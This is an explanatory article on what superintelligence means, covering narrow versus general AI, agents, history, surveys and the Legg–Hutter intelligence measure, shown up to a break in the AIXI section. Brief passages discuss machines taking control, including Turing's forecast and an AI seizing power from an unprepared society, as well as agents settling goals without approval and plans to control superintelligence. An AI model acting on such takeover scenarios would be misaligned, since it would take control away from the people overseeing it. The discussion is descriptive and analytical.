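# Superintelligence as the goal of AI research: what researchers mean by it and how it differs from narrow tools

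## What narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence, tool and agent mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence far beyond the human level. Several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies now name it as their goal, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. The usual starting point is a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied the word in *Superintelligence* (2014) to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He left open how anyone would build such a mind and whether it would have conscious experience (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*).

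Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was a little more concrete. It required a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community, which can do things no single person can but are worse than a person at many others. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Neither definition provides a way to measure intelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in quantifiable terms. That is a fair complaint about the book, although the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a formula in 2007.

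When researchers in this debate write that a machine "thinks" or "reasons", they mean that it solves problems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the example of a robot that finds its way around a room and carries out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. "Levels of AGI", a classification from Google DeepMind, likewise grades systems by what they achieve, regardless of how they achieve it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes.

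Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definition of a speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom explains this last form by analogy with animals. People do intellectual work that other species cannot do at all, and a quality superintelligence would similarly do work that people cannot.

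The three forms have different strengths. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, the outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. A collective does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and its owners could improve it by adding members or organising them better. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all of them could do the same tasks. Software could also combine the forms from the start. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that a single artificial superintelligence (ASI) might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

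### Narrow and general systems

A chess engine that beats every human alive does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it does only one thing. People once assumed that playing chess at grandmaster level required general intelligence, including abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps some idea of what the opponent was thinking. Programmers then found that a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough. Bostrom writes of such an engine, "It plays chess; it can do no other." The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) explains that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

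Narrow AI is built for one task or field, however good it is at it. Very capable narrow systems go by several names. Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, while *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) prefers "savants" and counts a pocket calculator among them. Genewein and colleagues exclude such systems from superintelligence, including two of their own company's most famous, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On these definitions, a superhuman result in one field does not amount to superintelligence, even if it is scientifically important.

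Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, but researchers disagree about which person to use for comparison. Genewein and colleagues use the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests ten areas of cognition. OpenAI's GPT-5, a new model at the time, scored 57 percent. Models of that period were strong at tasks that required knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories.

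Others think AI is already well past the threshold. In September 2026, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas argues that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He also complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul. That month, OpenAI had said that AGI might have arrived with its new model Astra, or might be close. Whether that was true depended a good deal on whose definition of AGI one used.

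### How a text predictor becomes an agent

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose: people use one trained model for many unrelated tasks. Training has two main stages. In the first, the model predicts the next word in a passage, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable, repeating this an enormous number of times. To do this seemingly narrow task well, a model has to pick up grammar and, as Musser writes, considerable knowledge of the world. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an answer or a series of actions, a scoring system rates the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests.

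After both stages the model still only turns an input into an output. To make an agent, developers put an ordinary program around the model and give it access to software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The program sends the model a goal, and the model outputs the name of a tool and an instruction for it. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model then takes as input to produce the next step. The loop runs until the model outputs that the job is done or the program reaches a limit on time or money. Saved notes let the agent carry a plan over from one day to the next. Jobs done with AI can now be large. Genewein and colleagues mention a codebase of 500,000 lines that was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

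An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no approval of each step. A tool returns an output when someone asks for it, and that person chooses the goal and takes any action. Computer scientists have never quite agreed on what an agent is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions, two of which differ on whose goal the agent pursues. In 1997, Franklin and Graesser described a system pursuing "its own agenda", while in 1999 Wooldridge required only that it meet its "design objectives".

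### Four properties that vary separately

Much of the confusion about superintelligence comes from treating four properties as one: how wide a range of tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how much it does without a person deciding or approving (its autonomy), and who chooses its goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that "Levels of AGI" already separates the first three, grading autonomy apart from performance and generality.

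An AI system can perform better at a task without becoming any broader. In 2012 the best Go programs played like very strong amateurs. AlphaGo later became superhuman but still played only Go. Breadth can also grow at a fixed level of performance, as with AlphaZero, a successor that was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore reject a simple division into narrow and general AI, and grade breadth in steps from a single speciality to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

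Autonomy is separate from both. On scales from 0 to 5, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a Waymo driverless car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. The car needed far less supervision but could do far fewer kinds of task. The same model can also become more or less autonomous when its owners change its software tools and permissions. For this reason *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) treats DeepMind's autonomy grades as a record of how people deploy a system, which is weak evidence of any capacity the system has to direct itself.

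*The Autonomous Agency Scale* also distinguishes "directed" autonomy, which is how much a system gets done once someone has told it to act, from pursuing goals it has set itself. A system could do the work of a whole organisation with no goal except the one its owners gave it. A system also doesn't need exceptional ability to choose its own goals. In 2023, Park and colleagues built simulated characters that ran on a language model and planned their own days in a virtual world, cooking breakfast and going to work.

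| System | Breadth | Level of ability | Autonomy | Who chooses the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Far above every human | Picks its own moves, within a game that a person starts | Its designers: win |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific task | Superhuman | Almost none: one output per request | The scientist using it |
| Chat assistant | Most tasks that involve text | Jagged | Low: answers, then waits | The user, request by request |
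| Coding agent | Mainly software, on top of a general-purpose model | Jagged, and high at much programming | High within a task | The user sets the task; the agent sets the steps |
| Hypothetical superintelligence | Virtually every field | Far above humans | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

Bostrom's definition fills only two cells of the table's last row. A superintelligence could be an agent with aims of its own, or it could just answer questions and wait for the next one. Whether anyone could keep it limited to answering questions is disputed.

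### One request, four systems

Suppose a doctor makes the request "find a treatment for this disease".

A protein-structure predictor cannot take the request. A biologist first has to work out which protein is at fault and enter its amino acid sequence. The predictor then returns a three-dimensional model of the protein, which may show where a drug molecule could attach. The biologist has to find out by other means whether attaching one would help a patient.

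A chat assistant accepts the request as it stands. Within minutes it returns a few pages about the biology of the disease, existing drugs that act on it and the results of past trials, and it may suggest a candidate that nobody has tried. Some of this may be wrong. Nothing further happens until the doctor checks it and decides what to do.

An agent might work on the same request for several weeks. It splits the goal into parts, searches the literature, lists suspect proteins and runs the structure predictor on each. It then compares existing drugs that might work. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems already do one version of this, in which groups of agents enter rival hypotheses about new uses for drugs into a kind of tournament. If its owners have given it a budget and permission, the agent orders laboratory tests. Most candidates fail, so it revises the list and orders more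 tests. At the end, the doctor has a shortlist with supporting data and a log of several hundred decisions that nobody approved individually.

Advocates expect a superintelligence to do better than the whole field of medicine would. By definition, it would outperform people at nearly every part of the job, from chemistry to trial design, and also at persuading regulators and patients if the definition includes social skills. It might find a treatment that would have taken human researchers decades, but it might also fail. Genewein and colleagues take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but they stress that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they do not regard a cure for ageing as assured. Some delays would also remain, because learning how patients fare five years after a treatment takes five years.

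This leaves open how much the superintelligence would do by itself. It could give the doctor a recipe and stop, or it could run the laboratory and the trial. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that treats patients directly through connected devices. Both could have the same medical knowledge.

In every version, the doctor chose the disease. But the request leaves out a lot, including how safe the treatment must be, what it may cost, and which patients matter most if no drug suits them all. With the structure predictor, people answer those questions, because it only predicts structures. The chat assistant can ask the doctor. An agent that works for weeks without asking has to settle many of them itself, and in doing so it chooses part of the goal.

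## How superintelligence became a stated goal, and how many researchers share it

Since the early decades of computing, some researchers have wanted to build machines that think, while others have wanted tools to help people think. The companies now pursuing superintelligence share both goals.

### Machines that think

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, but found the question too vague and replaced it with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 the average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He suggested that one way to build such a machine was to start with something like a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that machines would "eventually compete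 with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is a very broad ambition but still one of matching human ability.

A year later, Turing went further in a lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that once machines could think, it would probably not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He offered this as a forecast and did not urge anyone to bring it about.

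In August 1955 four American researchers, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study of what they called "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer. The meeting, held at Dartmouth College in 1956, gave the field its name.

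The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, turned self-improvement into an argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is very close to this, although Good wrote "all" where Bostrom later wrote "virtually all". Good's argument has four steps:

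1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it. Since those people managed to design this machine, it should be able to design a better one.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the process repeats. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

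The argument doesn't establish how much each redesign adds. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by an amount *g*, and each later one adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total improvement never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*). With a first gain of 10 units and *r* at one half, the machines could improve forever without gaining more than 20 units. If *r* stays at 1 or above, the total grows without limit, but Good gave no estimate of anything like *r*. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010), that an increase in intelligence has to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

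Good also compared his machine with the cleverest individual, but whole industries design computers. Much of their work is experiments and manufacturing, which a clever designer can plan better but cannot skip. A machine only a little better than the best engineer might design worse computers than a whole engineering department, unless its owners could run many copies of it.

Good wanted people to build the machine. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep ...". People who quote the line about the last invention often leave out this condition. Good seems to have become less confident that it would be met. According to James Barrat's book *Our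 Final Invention* (2013), he wrote in 1998 that "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps be "extinction".

### Machines that help people think

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider came to the subject in 1957 by recording what he did during the hours he supposedly spent thinking. He found that he spent about 85 percent of them getting into a position to think. On one occasion he needed to compare six sets of experimental results on how well people understand speech through noise. The experimenters had all measured noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures. He then saw the answer in a few seconds.

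In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider proposed giving those hours to a computer. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the machine did the routine work. This is the same division of work as between the doctor and the protein-structure predictor, except that he wanted a person and a computer to work much more closely, solving a problem together in real time.

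Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of the tasks then considered exclusively human, and he cited an Air Force estimate that AI would be able to solve militarily important problems alone by about 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most intellectually creative in history. So he disagreed with Good mainly about what to build in the meantime, and less about where the technology would end up.

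Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, wanted to use computers to improve human thinking, which he did not treat as a stage on the way to something else. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) he described a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system, and argued that changing any part could make the whole more capable. To show how much a tool affects its user, he had people write with a pencil tied to a brick. They wrote slowly and badly, and he suggested that a society with only such pencils would have developed different habits of thought.

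Engelbart also had a plan for self-improvement, three years before Good's paper. He proposed giving the new tools first to the researchers who made them, so they could make better ones. This loop is much like Good's, but it includes people. His laboratory later built the computer mouse and early systems for linked documents and shared editing, which he demonstrated in 1968.

### From narrow programs to AGI

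For a while the founders of AI expected quick success. Herbert Simon, who had been at Dartmouth, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But programs that solved toy problems failed on larger ones, and governments grew impatient. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field in 1973, and most British universities then lost their public funding for AI research. The money that returned in the 1980s went largely to expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists in one field. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which components a customer's computer order needed and had no other use. By 1986 it was saving its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year.

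This history made researchers wary of grand aims. In a report on the future of the field, a panel of its main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), wrote that AI went through several "winters" after promising too much, and that even many people who worked on machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed that they did rigorous statistics. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom speculated instead, which helps explain why the usual definition of superintelligence comes from a philosopher.

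Several of the founders thought that the field had given up too much. Minsky told an audience in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", and complained that no computer had common sense. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy wrote that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI". He thought they had done so partly by leaving to humans some of the work that a program with human-level intelligence would have to do itself, a division of labour that Licklider had proposed.

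Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, objected to special-purpose programs in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). Ten years later, he proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test, in which machines would take the examinations and trials that people take for ordinary jobs. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. He recommended building general systems that could learn a job, as people do, because building a separate program for each job would take too long.

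The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. He meant systems that could rival or surpass the human brain and replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation. Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested the same phrase to another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book about general AI systems. The book came out in 2007, and the first conference on AGI followed in 2008.

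Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account of the term "AGI" in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, it caught on mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI", and only secondarily because it described an essential end state of intelligence. People saw that a chess program could beat the world champion but do nothing else, and concluded that they needed general AI instead. This account fits the history well. It also helps explain why researchers disagree so much about the threshold for AGI, since the people who adopted the term were clearer about what they were rejecting than about what would count as success.

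Most academics avoided the idea of superintelligence. In 2008 the president of AAAI commissioned a panel to study the long-term future of AI, including the possibility that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. Its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Good's idea had some committed supporters by then, but it was hardly a research programme for the field.

### Superintelligence becomes a company mission

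Legg helped to found DeepMind in London in 2010, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco in 2015. Both aimed at general intelligence from the beginning. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and does not mention superintelligence. Like Nilsson's test, this definition concerns paid work, but it is stricter because the systems must outperform people and be highly autonomous. A system that knew more than any expert but only answered questions might not qualify.

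OpenAI adopted the word "superintelligence" in earnest to describe a danger. In *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of July 2023, Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. They said they chose the word over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a four-year effort to work out how to control such systems. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then use many copies of it to work out how to align later, more capable systems. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

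The next month Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose "one goal and one product" is a safe superintelligence. Sutskever has since described that product mainly as a very fast learner. By then a company could raise a great deal of money for superintelligence alone, without promising investors anything useful before it was built.

In *Reflections* (January 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define that sense. A few lines later he wrote that "superintelligent tools" could speed up scientific discovery, so the essay combines Good's level of ability with Engelbart's vocabulary. In June 2025 he described OpenAI as, before anything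 else, "a superintelligence research company".

Competitors adopted the word within months. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025 and promised everyone a personal superintelligence. In November, Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team and said the team's systems would stay under human control.

OpenAI's more recent language is less direct. In the April statement *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the 2018 mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. He uses the word "superintelligence" once, to contrast a future in which a few companies hold power by "using and controlling superintelligence" with one in which people hold it in a decentralised way. His stated goal is to spread "truly general AI" as widely as OpenAI can. That goal concerns who should have the technology and reveals little about how capable OpenAI wants it to become, so it doesn't show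 that the company has lowered its ambitions.

Critics have long suspected that companies talk about extreme outcomes partly as advertising, to make their work seem momentous and draw attention away from harms they are already causing. AAAI reports this suspicion but is not fully persuaded, since it is not obvious that a company benefits from saying its product could end humanity. Whether or not the companies are sincere, researchers join them and investors fund them because of what they say they are building.

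### What researchers at large want

The AAAI panel asked the survey question that comes closest to testing whether most of the profession shares the goal that a few companies have adopted. The panel's 24 members surveyed the society's community and received 475 responses. About a fifth of respondents were students, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19 percent worked in corporate research. More than half were in North America.

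*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites survey results in which 77 percent of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23 percent chose AGI. It also reports that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

Some of the 77 percent who chose an acceptable level of risk over the pursuit of AGI may also support AGI. Respondents had to choose between the two aims, although a person could easily hold both, and few researchers would want to be on record against an acceptable level of risk. The choice was also about AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. On a separate question, 70 percent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until developers had complete safety mechanisms.

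The AGI percentages may also rest on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on and only a little over 55 percent chose reasoning. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* generalized the result to the whole profession, which a survey of this size and make-up can't support. The forecast about scaling also predates the models of 2026, some of which people in the industry already describe as AGI.

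O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024, wrote to 99,516 of them, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Of these respondents, 51 percent agreed or strongly agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24 percent disagreed, and 25 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so people who agreed may have had very different machines in mind. People can also think AGI is inevitable and dread it, but those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

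The same researchers named their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 percent, while about 3 percent named existential risk and 2 percent named advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than as potential superintelligence. The evidence for that is rather thin, because asking for a single worry shows only what comes to mind first. A researcher who named fraud might still expect superintelligence, or be trying to build it. The answers do show that superintelligence was not at the front of most researchers' minds in 2024.

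AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the best-known survey of the field, with 2,778 respondents in October 2023. No later round appears to be public. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, recruited people who had published at leading conferences and journals and asked them mainly for forecasts. One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers.

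Researchers in the survey also assessed a modern form of Good's argument, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Roughly half thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly right. A little over a third said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, and slightly more said the same of faster progress.

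O'Donovan and colleagues object that this kind of survey treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The gap between 2047 and 2116 gives the criticism some support. Newer work has still mostly kept to forecasts. For LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters answered questions in April and May 2026 about the speed of AI progress and its effects on the United States.

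None of these results shows what share of researchers want to build superintelligence. The closest figure is the 23 percent who put AGI first, in a small and mostly academic sample. On that evidence, only a minority of researchers share the goal, though they have most of the computing power. Most researchers in the London survey thought the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities.

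### One word for every kind of AI

While companies were raising their aims to superintelligence, the US government applied the name to the AI they had already built. President Donald Trump had wanted to rename AI since at least July 2025, when he complained that he disliked anything artificial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that his government would call the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI. Amanda Caswell pointed out that day in Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already meant something entirely different.

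A week later, the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) required federal agencies to use the new term in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The order changes no legal definitions, as the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

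For now the order borrows the definition of AI already in federal law, which is a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a given set of "human-defined objectives" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The definition sets no minimum for breadth or ability, so an email spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. On a literal reading, a real superintelligence that chose its own goals would fall outside the term, because humans would not have defined its objectives.

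Agencies have complied unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's technical guidelines on AI, renamed its main page on the subject the day after the order. The renamed page, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original date and still directs readers to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to keep it too, except for language models that have reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

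Trump's argument for the change is that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". Few people in AI research are likely to confuse ordinary software, such as a spam filter, with Bostrom's hypothetical mind because of a government style rule. People who worry about AI risk have argued more about a less obvious stretching of the term. They complain that companies and commentators now apply "superintelligence" to jagged systems, which may be brilliant at some programming tasks but lose track of long jobs and are roughly human-level overall. They point out that if these systems count, it is hard to say why a chess computer or a pocket calculator should not.

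Some researchers would accept a looser use of the word "superintelligence". They argue that people will always stretch a short, exciting term, and that existing systems need a name too. They would keep a clumsier phrase, "overwhelming superintelligence", for an AI that could out-plan all of humanity, hoping that nobody will want to use it in marketing. Others reply that the original word has the right history and associations, and that specialists should not abandon it whenever an advertiser uses it.

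The disagreement is also substantive, because Good and Bostrom compared a machine with individual people, and a system could be cleverer than any one person and still lose a contest with governments, companies and armies working together. Conversely, an AI might seize power from a badly prepared society without being vastly more intelligent than its members, as some human rulers have. Some of those in the dispute therefore prefer to speak of AI capable of taking over. That term describes the danger more exactly, but whether it applies depends on people's defences as well as on the machine.

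## Superintelligence as ability above all human experts in nearly every field

Bostrom required a superintelligence to greatly exceed people in virtually every field, but he did not specify which people or by how much. Genewein and colleagues try to settle both questions in *From AGI to ASI*, the fullest recent statement of this view. Two of the 14 authors are Legg and Hutter, and the paper draws on their 2007 formula to place machine intelligence on one continuous scale, with AGI some way up and superintelligence much higher. Its working definition, however, is in ordinary language.

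### Better than a whole research field

An artificial superintelligence, in this sense, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. Genewein and colleagues compare this human team to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The superintelligence would also work about ten times faster, so it would have roughly a year to produce a better result. It would have to do this for virtually all tasks and fields of human activity.

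The imaginary team is so large partly because a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies. Comparing it with one person would require deciding whether those copies were one system or many, and using a large team avoids that question. The team can also recruit from the whole human population and choose the size that works best, since one brilliant person sometimes does better than a committee.

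The comparison limits people to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. The authors think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that.

The breadth requirement excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold. It also applies to general-purpose systems, which could surpass all human experts on one problem and fall short on many others. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-made proof from 2026 that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One such proof, however remarkable, cannot establish that a system would succeed reliably everywhere else.

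The paper also considers a second definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to what it can do. The paper rejects this definition because it could set a much higher bar, since people working with a powerful AI might still contribute something long after the AI alone had overtaken every purely human team. The name also makes it easy to forget that people would still have to use the system to get results they found worthwhile, even if they could no longer help with the thinking.

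### Levels of AGI

An older Google DeepMind scheme compares systems with individuals instead of teams. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, proposed a ladder of performance based on percentiles of human ability, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise as follows:

| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | As good as the median skilled adult |
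| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the table that lists the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow systems at level 4. Morris and colleagues placed the language models of the time only at level 1 among general systems. They graded what a system can do, whether or not it is in use, because legal or safety concerns might keep a very capable system out of service. *Defining AI Agents* explains that they also wanted the tasks to have some real-world value.

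Genewein and colleagues describe their standard as similar to level 5, except that the system has to beat large groups of experts. A system slightly better at physics than the best living physicist would be superhuman on the ladder, but the world's physicists together might still achieve far more. The system would meet the higher standard only if its owners could run many copies that worked well together.

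The two schemes also differ at the lower levels, although Genewein and colleagues treat them as equivalent there. They describe AGI as median human ability and equate it with level 2, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe level 2 as the ability of the median *skilled* adult. Most people cannot read an X-ray, so a system could match the median human at radiology and still be of no use to a hospital.

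*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the percentiles need more specification before anyone can turn a test result into a level. The scheme also has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and these decisions remain tied to the company that wrote it. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists human cognitive abilities to measure AI systems against.

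### Intelligence as a single number

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that did not depend on people. IQ scores were unsuitable because they only place someone within a population, and the population of machines changes constantly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then defines each part of that phrase mathematically.

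In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. The rules determine when the player earns a reward, so describing the environment also describes the goal.

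An agent's score is its performance in every such environment, added up with different weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, including its way of giving rewards.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.
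- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
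- **Σ** (sigma) means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence. It lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

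Deep Blue gets a very low score. Chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue scores little in any other. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learning program, which records which actions led to reward after which observations, would score higher because it could learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

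The formula comes from Hutter's earlier work on a theoretical agent called AIXI, a name that combines "AI" with the Greek letter xi. AIXI chooses each action in three steps:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. Shorter programs start with higher probabilities, in line with the weights in the formula.
2. It updates these probabilities in the light of everything that has happened so far. Programs that predicted events well gain probability, and those that predicted badly lose it.
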